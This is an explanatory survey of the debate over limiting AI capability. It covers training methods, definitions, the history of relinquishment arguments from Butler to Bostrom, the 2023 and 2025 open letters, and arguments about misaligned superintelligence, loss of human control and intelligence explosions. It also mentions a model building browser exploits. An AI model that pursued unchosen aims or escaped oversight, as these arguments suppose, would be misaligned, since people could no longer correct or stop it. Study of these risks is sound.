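# Should machines be kept from becoming highly capable? The arguments for and against limiting AI

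## What would it mean to limit how capable machines become?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to do work that people do with their minds, such as translating, programming or proving theorems. The dispute over limiting it concerns capability, meaning what a system can do, not what people use it for or what the law permits. Most technology law does not limit capability. States license drivers and police the roads, for example, but they mostly let engineers build engines as powerful as they can. Some researchers, company heads and legislators now think AI needs rules that limit how capable the machines themselves become. Others think such rules would be unnecessary or harmful.

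Their arguments turn partly on how these machines come into being, because nobody designs the abilities of a modern AI system one by one.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The GPT and Claude models, made by the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, come up most often in this debate. Each is a neural network, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes as a set of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the network's score on some task. Engineers choose the data, the size of the network and the scoring method, but they do not write the rules that determine how the finished network works, and they can learn very little from reading its weights.

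The first stage is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and program code, and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. The computer then adjusts the weights slightly to make the piece that actually follows more probable. It repeats this over trillions of pieces. Grammar, facts and some grasp of arithmetic and argument all help with prediction, so a network trained only to predict text learns a good deal of each.

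Developers measure how well a model predicts text with perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the pieces of text that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Developers also count the arithmetic operations used in training, in units called FLOP, and call the total the training compute. More compute has so far produced more capability in a fairly regular way, which is a large part of why companies keep building bigger data centers.

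A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further on worked examples and on people's ratings of its answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), an article about tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a code editor and letting it work through many steps by itself.

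Developers find out what a model can do largely by testing it after it is built, and no one can limit a capability by deleting a line of code. Abilities also tend to develop together. For example, a model that has become better at programming has usually become better at finding security holes as well.

### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, though definitions vary. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which sets a higher bar than matching them. Aguirre distrusts the phrase "human-level" because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that answers every question better than any expert but does nothing until asked could well count as AGI by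 OpenAI's wording, but not by Aguirre's.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, limited to economically relevant domains, and concede that there is no agreed definition. This creates a difficulty for legislators, who have to put a definition into law.

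Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct a system. A badly aligned system might be weak enough for its owners to switch off. Conversely, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* raises the possibility that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

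Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the term to any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. Forecasters who fear runaway progress usually mean something narrower, a loop that runs with little human help. Two people can therefore agree about what is happening at a laboratory but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there.

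### Where capability stands in late 2026

OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and said he had found it working with Claude. James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof is right, Engadget reported in *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, though it had not yet been fully confirmed. The models' judgment is weaker. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Limits have become a practical question mainly because of the work that AI does on AI. Four METR researchers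 spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded on 5 November that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

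### What, for how long, and for whom

A call to "limit AI" leaves open what the limit covers, how long it lasts and whom it binds. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from people who answer one of these questions and assume that their answer settles the others.

A limit could apply to a machine's intelligence, breadth or autonomy. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed a limit on intelligence on 30 November 2026. They want a ceiling on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A limit on breadth would still allow chess programs, which have long been far better than any human player but which nobody proposes to ban, because they do nothing else. A limit on autonomy would leave people to approve each step. Aguirre objects to the combination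 of all three properties. He accepts what he calls Tool AI, which may be very capable as long as it lacks the full combination and people can control it.

A narrower limit would cover particular dangerous skills. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, gave a model called GLM 5.3 published security fixes for the Firefox web browser that had not yet reached users. The model identified the weaknesses from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A limit on dangerous skills would try to hold back this ability without affecting the model's French or chemistry. A law against breaking into computers, by contrast, restricts what people may do with GLM 5.3 without changing what the model can do.

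Limits also differ in how long they last. A limit can be permanent, run for a fixed time, or hold until stated conditions are met. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre helped to found, asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A fixed pause like this ends on schedule, whether or not anyone has learned anything in the meantime. A conditional ban needs someone to judge whether the conditions are met, and if no one can ever show that they are, the ban becomes effectively permanent. A limit can also restrict how fast capability grows without restricting how far it can go. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an agreement to cap the growth of frontier capability at a certain rate per year.

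The third question is who must comply. A company can bind itself, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A country can bind the companies within its borders, but national laws like those proposed in the American and British bills of 2026 can't directly bind companies elsewhere. A limit can also bind everyone, through something like the international inspectorate that OpenAI proposed in 2023, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear programs.

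Objections that sound general often apply to only one of these cases. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As Roussel and colleagues present the argument, this warning was about a halt by the United States alone, so a person could accept it and still favor a halt that bound China too.

### Five positions

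Permanent relinquishment means deciding never to develop a technology because its dangers are too great. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for it in 2000, saying that machines able to copy themselves could do damage no one could contain.

A conditional prohibition is a ban that stays in force until stated conditions are met. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for one. Aguirre also takes this position, although his talk of closing the gates can sound like Joy's. He allows that humanity may one day choose to build such systems, but argues that because the decision is irreversible, it should wait for the scientific understanding and institutions needed to make it safely.

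Those who favor pacing would let development continue at a limited rate, with safeguards required at each step. Altman has said explicitly that pacing does not mean stopping. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he argues that alignment and safety techniques must stay ahead of gains in capability, and that this is worth some loss of speed.

Ordinary regulation addresses uses and harms, as the law does with medicines or cars. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, favors a version of this approach. He and Sayash Kapoor have described AI as a "normal technology" whose risks depend mostly on how people deploy it, so they think rules should govern deployment. A person can favor this approach for some systems and stricter rules for others. In 2023, OpenAI thought society's usual approaches were adequate for the models of that time and wanted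 special treatment only for systems above a high capability threshold.

Accelerationists oppose any cap on AI capability and any deliberate slowing of its development. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that slowing AI would lead to deaths that faster development would have prevented.

| Position | What the limit covers | How long it lasts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent relinquishment (Joy) | The technology itself, and research leading to it | For good | Everyone |
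| Conditional prohibition (Aguirre) | Systems that join high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Until science and institutions are ready | All developers, through governments |
| Pacing (Altman) | General capability, one threshold at a time | Until safeguards for the next step are in place | Frontier companies first |
| Ordinary regulation (Narayanan) | Uses and harms | As long as the use carries the risk | Mainly those who deploy AI |
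| Acceleration (Andreessen) | Nothing | No time | Nobody |

Altman and Aguirre both publicly support limits on superintelligence. Suppose a company's newest model has met the agreed standard of monitorability, which roughly means that people can follow what it is doing and catch misbehavior. The company wants to train a successor that is smarter, broader and able to work alone for weeks. The scheme OpenAI outlined would let the company proceed up to the next threshold, and the limit would rise as confidence in the safeguards grew. Aguirre would forbid the successor because it combines the three properties he wants kept apart. He would lift the ban only if humanity as a whole deliberately decided to, and he gives no date for that decision.

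They also differ over who should act first. According to Free Press Journal, Altman wrote in September that companies need not wait for legislation and that government was most clearly needed for international coordination. Aguirre wants governments to act first by setting legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, with part of the enforcement built into the chips.

*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. This conditional halt puts him nearer to Aguirre than to Altman. But his condition, as reported, is technical, whereas the signatories of the 2025 Statement also require "strong public buy-in", which a laboratory cannot supply however good its safety research is.

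## How did the dispute over giving up a technology begin?

The fear that machines will overtake people, and the proposal to stop improving them before they do, are both older than the computer. *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, applied Darwin's theory of evolution, then less than four years old, to steam engines and watches. Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand's sheep country, wrote it under the name Cellarius. He argued that machines develop much as species do, except that people take the place of natural selection by keeping and improving the designs that are useful to them. People had begun to build machines that regulate themselves, and he concluded that they were making their own successors. Butler expected these successors to treat people kindly, as a farmer treats his horses, because they would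 need people to feed and repair them. He still called for the destruction of every machine, and wrote that if anyone replied that this had become impossible, the reply would prove that human servitude had already begun.

Nine years later, in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler imagined a country that had carried out the idea. A treatise on machines started a revolution there some five hundred years before the narrator arrives. Its author admits that the machines of his day are harmless, but he fears how fast they are changing. He sees no prospect of human abilities improving nearly as fast, so he wants to destroy the most advanced machines while people still can. He also admits that the population has grown because of steam power, and that withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the population without adding any food. A rival author replies that machines are only extra limbs. A spade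 lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once, so a machine can no more supplant its owner than his leg can.

The Erewhonians side with the first author and then have to decide which machines to destroy. They argue for years over a laundry mangle before agreeing to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. A civil war kills half the population, by some accounts, and the party opposed to machines fights it with every known improvement in weaponry and several new ones. Butler was writing satire rather than campaigning against machines. He denied that he was laughing at Darwin and hinted that his real target was another book's misuse of analogy. But people who propose real limits still face the difficulties he invented for the Erewhonians.

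A century later, in the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's typed remarks into questions. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote in a review at the time that Weizenbaum was moved to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) because people responded to ELIZA as if it had empathy. Another review, RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, describes the book's purpose as showing that there are things computers ought not to do and research that nobody ought to carry out.

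Weizenbaum granted that artificial intelligence might be possible, but he distinguished deciding from choosing, as SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can reduce to rules. Choosing takes judgment, which draws on compassion and other things that he thought computers would always lack. For example, a program might work out a prison sentence from a table of offenses, but whether to show mercy would be a choice. He concluded that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, a rule quoted in The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*. He also thought that computers were already doing harm by encouraging in people an "ever more mechanistic image" of themselves, a phrase that *The Limits of Computation* quotes from his book.

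A rule about which tasks machines may perform restricts their use without limiting their capability, but Weizenbaum also opposed some research. He objected to work on automatic speech recognition because he saw no pressing need for it and thought its side effects would be irreversible and hard to foresee. He expected it to make listening in on conversations much easier.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote a scathing draft review. McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made it hard to tell what he believed. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) retorted that McCarthy had nearly ruined his own review by repeatedly blaming the book's positions on "new left" ideology. McCarthy's complaint about vagueness is partly fair, because an engineer can't use a word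 like "wisdom" to decide which programs not to write. Weizenbaum's argument also gives little guidance about machines that are dangerous even when they aren't used for tasks that require wisdom.

### Bill Joy's argument

Bill Joy wrote about that kind of danger in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for the magazine Wired. He traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots and become nearly immortal. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most described people handing decisions to machines because the machines decided better, until society grew so complex and dependent that switching them off "would amount to suicide". Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw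 some merit in his reasoning. It is close to what Butler's revolutionary said about steam.

Joy's own argument begins with self-replication. He grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices atom by atom) and robotics together because each could produce things that copy themselves, and so could multiply in a way that bombs cannot. Joy knew about runaway copying from his work on computer networks, where at worst it disables machines, but a runaway organism or device would do physical damage. In the extreme case, which nanotechnologists called gray goo, microscopic replicators would outcompete natural bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Intelligent robots worried him for the same reason. He expected computers to be powerful enough for them by about 2030, and thought it would then be a small step to robots that make improved copies of themselves.

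Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to need large sites, so few besides states could build them. Joy thought that the new technologies would require little more than knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and individuals. He remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, whereas the weapons of the twentieth century had come mostly from government laboratories.

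This point only partly fits today's AI. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centers, which no lone extremist could build and an inspector could probably find. In that respect, AI is more like uranium enrichment than Joy supposed. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The attacks on Firefox that GLM 5.3 built for about $1,000 each are much closer to what he feared.

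Joy then used the history of the atomic bomb to argue against waiting to see what happens. Fear that Hitler would get the bomb first had driven J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American project. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some physicists thought the work should perhaps stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing so that the new United Nations would know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy suspected that the project really continued because it had momentum and the first test was so close. The physicists had worried that the test might set fire to the atmosphere, but they went ahead after a calculation put the chance at three in a million. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic work, but the United Nations never adopted the plan. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had hydrogen bombs. Joy concluded that people rarely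 stop a project midway and that a race is very hard to end once it starts, so the decision to hold back has to come early. He added that there might be no obvious final test as a warning, and that self-replication could arrive as suddenly as the news of the first cloned mammal.

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out alternatives. He rejected emigrating into space because it would abandon most of humanity, and the survivors might well take their problems with them. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy answered that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, as a faulty immune system attacks the body, and that shields against the other technologies would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. His remaining option was to limit the development of technologies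 that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His short list of options weakens this argument, because he did not seriously consider giving up a few specific designs, or delaying a technology until its safeguards were ready.

Joy acknowledged that enforcement would be difficult. He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons, but pointed out that the new technologies have no clear line between military and commercial work. Inspectors would therefore have to examine ordinary companies on an unprecedented scale, with new legal protection for trade secrets. Scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to expose violations. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom. He never specified exactly which research should stop, and his critics mostly interpreted his proposal as broadly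 as possible.

### Which replies answered him?

A critic can answer Joy by accepting that these technologies will come and will be dangerous, but arguing that giving them up would fail or do more harm than good. Someone who argues only that the technologies won't come is disputing his forecast, and has no reply if it turns out to be right.

Kurzweil shared Joy's forecast, much of which Joy had got from him. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such machines impossible. But he thought Joy's remedy was too broad. Stopping bioengineering, he argued, would mean telling millions of cancer patients that nobody would develop their treatments. Nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because the general trend toward smaller devices was leading to it. He wrote that a ban would drive the work underground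 and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, including terrorists.

Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular designs and keeping the field. One example was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Another was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. A machine built this way has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server each time, and whoever runs the server can refuse. Kurzweil also wanted oversight by regulators, technical defenses for each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He noted that intelligence agencies were already using automatic word spotting on telephone calls, which is very close to what Weizenbaum had worried about.

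Kurzweil used the computer virus as a test case. When self-replicating programs first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks. Instead defenses improved, and by his estimate the damage came to less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers. To the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone, he replied that society would respond far more intensely to something that did. This reply is incomplete, because antivirus companies usually write a fix after some machines have been infected. The world can absorb those losses, but the first outbreak of a lethal replicator might do damage that no later fix could undo. The broadcast architecture also restrains only people who choose to adopt it. Still, Kurzweil accepted the danger Joy described and offered a remedy that Joy's list of options had left out.

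The philosopher Max More was less conciliatory. His reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), came from the Extropy Institute, which promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. More thought it obvious that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised both cures and military power. They had failed to prevent the spread even of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. If only responsible people gave up the research, they would be disarming themselves while others continued it. More concluded that open societies should speed up their research to have defenses ready first.

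This too is an answer to Joy, and the point about partial compliance is a serious one. But More's alternative depends on the open societies staying ahead, and he does not explain how they would keep their lead if nobody can stop others from working on the same things. He gives less support for his charge of oppression. He stated that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and fail anyway, but left the argument for another occasion. In this essay he only warns that coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia, and reminds readers that past attempts to limit knowledge relied on burning books and on state control of science.

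More also called relinquishment unethical, because billions of people suffer from diseases that the new technologies might cure. He described aging as an extinction of humanity that happens one person at a time. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might win eternity. Relinquishment looks like a good bet only if it would probably work and require little sacrifice, and More denied both. Even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, he would not necessarily choose it, because he found mere survival inadequate. Evidence about technology could not settle that last disagreement, since a reader who puts the survival of humanity first can accept everything More says about disease and still disagree with him about survival.

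More believed people should absorb intelligent machines into their bodies and organizations, so that they "become part of us." His plan builds on the same idea as the second Erewhonian author's argument that machines are extra limbs. Even so, More granted that a runaway superintelligence was a real danger and that people should put more thought into ways of limiting it.

Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, raised a different objection in *Not By Reason Alone* (Dertouzos, 2000). He called it arrogant to suppose that anyone could tell in advance what a technology would lead to. His colleagues had built shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor. The American military's research agency built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, to avoid buying more machines. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which nobody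 had planned. Engineers designed radar for war, and it became a foundation of air travel. He added that even hindsight doesn't help much, since people still can't agree whether cars have been good for society, and he doubted that they could choose now which technologies to forgo.

Kurzweil dismissed this as "irrelevant" in a letter that Technology Review printed with a rejoinder as *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He wrote that nobody has to foresee every use of biotechnology to see the danger of every college laboratory being able to make a self-replicating pathogen. That seems right, but Dertouzos's point is still a relevant objection to Joy's proposal, because a policy of giving up the most dangerous research requires somebody to identify it beforehand. However, ignorance of the future is no more a reason to proceed than to stop. Dertouzos advised staying vigilant and being ready to stop "when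 danger is imminent". That works only if there is warning of the danger, and Joy had argued that there might not be.

Dertouzos's other argument only doubted the forecast. He wrote that faster chips would not make machines smarter, and that he saw nothing on the research horizon that would. In the rejoinder he was more careful, and said that nobody had a basis for asserting that machine intelligence would or would not arrive. Models that write proofs and find security holes have since made his first opinion, and this part of his reply, out of date. In *Response to Bill Joy and Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid complained that such visions consider technological systems but not social ones. Their complaint is also mostly about how Joy made his predictions, though it does suggest that a society might change course as a technology arrives.

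### Changing the order of inventions

Joy and his critics argued mainly about whether to have a technology at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when it should arrive and what should exist by then.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. He called this the technological completion conjecture. The reasoning is that most capabilities can be reached by several routes, so if one team gives up, another will approach the problem from a neighboring field. Kurzweil's remark about miniaturization is an example of this.

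The conjecture is conditional and sets no date, so it does not prove that bans are futile. It allows that a worldwide halt might work for as long as people kept it up, and it implies that anything less would delay a technology. That delay can be valuable, depending on what people do with the time.

Bostrom's other idea, differential technological development, follows from this. He had proposed it in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which are risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The idea is that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. Suppose that a cheap way to synthesize viruses and a fast way to make vaccines are both ten years away. The world will eventually get both, but if extra funding brings the vaccine method five years sooner, people will already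 have a defense when the viruses arrive.

It is less clear how to apply this to AI. Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligence could help protect people from dangerous biotechnology and nanotechnology, which is a reason to develop it before they mature. But because it is dangerous itself, there is also a reason to do the research on controlling it first. Some research could both reduce the danger and increase it. A better understanding of how models reason, for example, would help people supervise them, but might also help a company build a more capable one.

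Dertouzos's objection therefore applies here too, because somebody still has to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance. Joy's doubts about shields were a version of the same worry. But the idea requires much less foresight than relinquishment, because a rough comparison is enough and a funder who guesses wrong can move the money. Altman's pacing is an application of the idea, since he wants alignment techniques to stay ahead of gains in capability. Those who favor a conditional prohibition want the same order of events but would enforce it by law.

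### The letters of 2023 and 2025

For two decades the dispute was mostly among technologists and philosophers. It became a public one on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if companies could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

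More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to Roussel and colleagues. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In polling from that year, about 60 percent of Americans supported the pause, but no leading company adopted it. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but also that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. The pause would also have been hard to apply, because OpenAI had not disclosed how large GPT-4 was or how much compute had gone into training it, so a rival could not easily have known whether the pause covered its next model.

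That May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies the current systems. Company heads could sign it more easily than the March letter because it didn't commit anyone to stopping work on AI.

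The Future of Life Institute asked for considerably more in October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The ban is stricter than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter because it has no time limit. It is also less immediately disruptive, because it covers systems that do not yet exist, whereas the letter would have stopped the next round of training. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or when a system under development counts as superintelligence.

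Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, and so did people with little else in common, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The company heads who had signed the sentence of 2023 did not. The institute's own polling found that 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A campaigning organization's poll deserves some caution, but a Reuters/Ipsos survey supported the result, as Roussel and colleagues report. (Two of them, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, are affiliated with the institute.)

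Companies went on developing more capable models, and most critics of the Statement argued that it was not feasible. To support its warning about China, the American Enterprise Institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a road map to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The warning extends More's argument about disarming the responsible to rival countries.

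## Why do some hold that superintelligence should not be built?

Critics who say that nobody could enforce a ban on superintelligence have not shown that building it would be wise. The case against building it rests mainly on loss of control, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put that case most bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They mean the title literally, though with a condition. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote it, the claim covers any superintelligence that people build "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI. The argument has four premises:

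1. Present methods, developed further, can produce a superintelligence.
2. Training gives such a system aims that nobody chose.
3. A superintelligence pursuing those aims would not leave humanity alive.
4. There is no second try, because a failure leaves nobody able to correct it.

If all four premises are true, whoever builds a superintelligence first dies along with everyone else, so no one gains by building it first. The argument supports a conditional ban rather than a permanent one, since better methods or understanding could make some of the premises false.

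Bengio and Hinton's version of the argument requires only a substantial probability of disaster, not certainty. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio starts from the fact that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend. Because extinction would be irreversible, he thinks people who say there is nothing to worry about should have to provide very strong evidence, but he finds that they mostly offer intuitions.

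He had already suggested a way to put a number on the risk in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. It takes four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation stays roughly as it is. P(A) is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. P(B) is the chance that someone then deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic. P(C) is the chance that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P(D) is the chance that existing defenses protect us anyway. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

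P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The middle factor is the chance of misuse, misalignment or both, assuming the two are independent. Suppose P(A) is 50 percent, P(B) and P(C) are 30 percent each, and defenses work 80 percent of the time. The risk is then about 5 percent, or about a quarter of 1 percent if defenses work 99 percent of the time. The formula is crude, but it helps locate the disagreements. LeCun's doubts about language models are a reason to lower P(A), while Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary safeguards is a reason to raise P(D).

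### Can present methods produce a superintelligence?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta for years. He has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text, which contains only a small part of what people know about the world. A small child learns how objects fall and break by watching and handling them, before she can read. LeCun also thinks that producing an answer piece by piece is a poor substitute for planning, which means predicting the results of different actions and choosing among them. He thinks human-level AI will need an internal model of the physical world, which he doesn't expect larger language models to acquire.

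Bengio, who has debated LeCun many times, accepted in 2024 that chatbots reasoned and planned less well than people. But he pointed out that AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human Go players, already planned better than people within that game. The missing step was to combine such planning with a language model's knowledge. Developers have since partly done this by training language models with reinforcement learning, and the models now help to prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. LeCun's doubt looks weaker than it did in 2024, though models designed poor tests for METR, which suggests that something is still missing.

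LeCun's objection is mostly about the method. He thinks machines will eventually reach human-level intelligence, and he works on a different way of getting them there. Even if he is right, a system of his kind would presumably still be a trained network whose weights nobody wrote, so the other three premises might apply to it too. His view is a good reason to expect more time, but a much weaker reason to think the result would be safe.

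Bengio also argues that an AI could start something dangerous if it matched the best people at AI research, even if it lacked other human abilities, because a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Twenty-two researchers developed this idea in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (28 September 2026). They include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and that number could grow with each better model.

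The authors, who signed in a personal capacity, do not claim that this will happen. According to InfoCom's account of the paper, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), shortages of hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent the loop. But the authors think preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome these obstacles.

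How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on the work that is hard to automate. By August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier, by the company's own count. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research and development would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. This calculation leaves out the help AI gives with work that people still lead, which is one reason METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic can be higher. Still, a company could automate most of its research and see only a moderate acceleration until it automated the last few tasks.

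In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord analyzed the loop mathematically and found that growth which heads toward infinity at a fixed date is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. Much depends on the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. For example, each new model might double the speed of progress, with the first round taking six months. If every round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If building and testing a model always takes at least a month, at most twelve do. Twelve doublings would still multiply the speed about 4,000 times, so Ord's result is not much comfort to anyone worried about losing control. Ord himself notes that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite at a fixed date.

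The 22 signatories name three dangers. Capabilities might grow faster than society can adapt, which could bring engineered pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure and widespread upheaval in jobs. People might lose oversight of the automated research. A company or state with a small lead might gain a decisive advantage, and even the prospect of that could provoke a war. The signatories want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies, require reports on how much research AI is doing, and prepare emergency plans. They also propose limits on how fast capability may grow and the power to stop high-stakes experiments. These measures fall short of a ban on superintelligence, which may be why senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic could sign alongside Hinton and Bengio, who want one.

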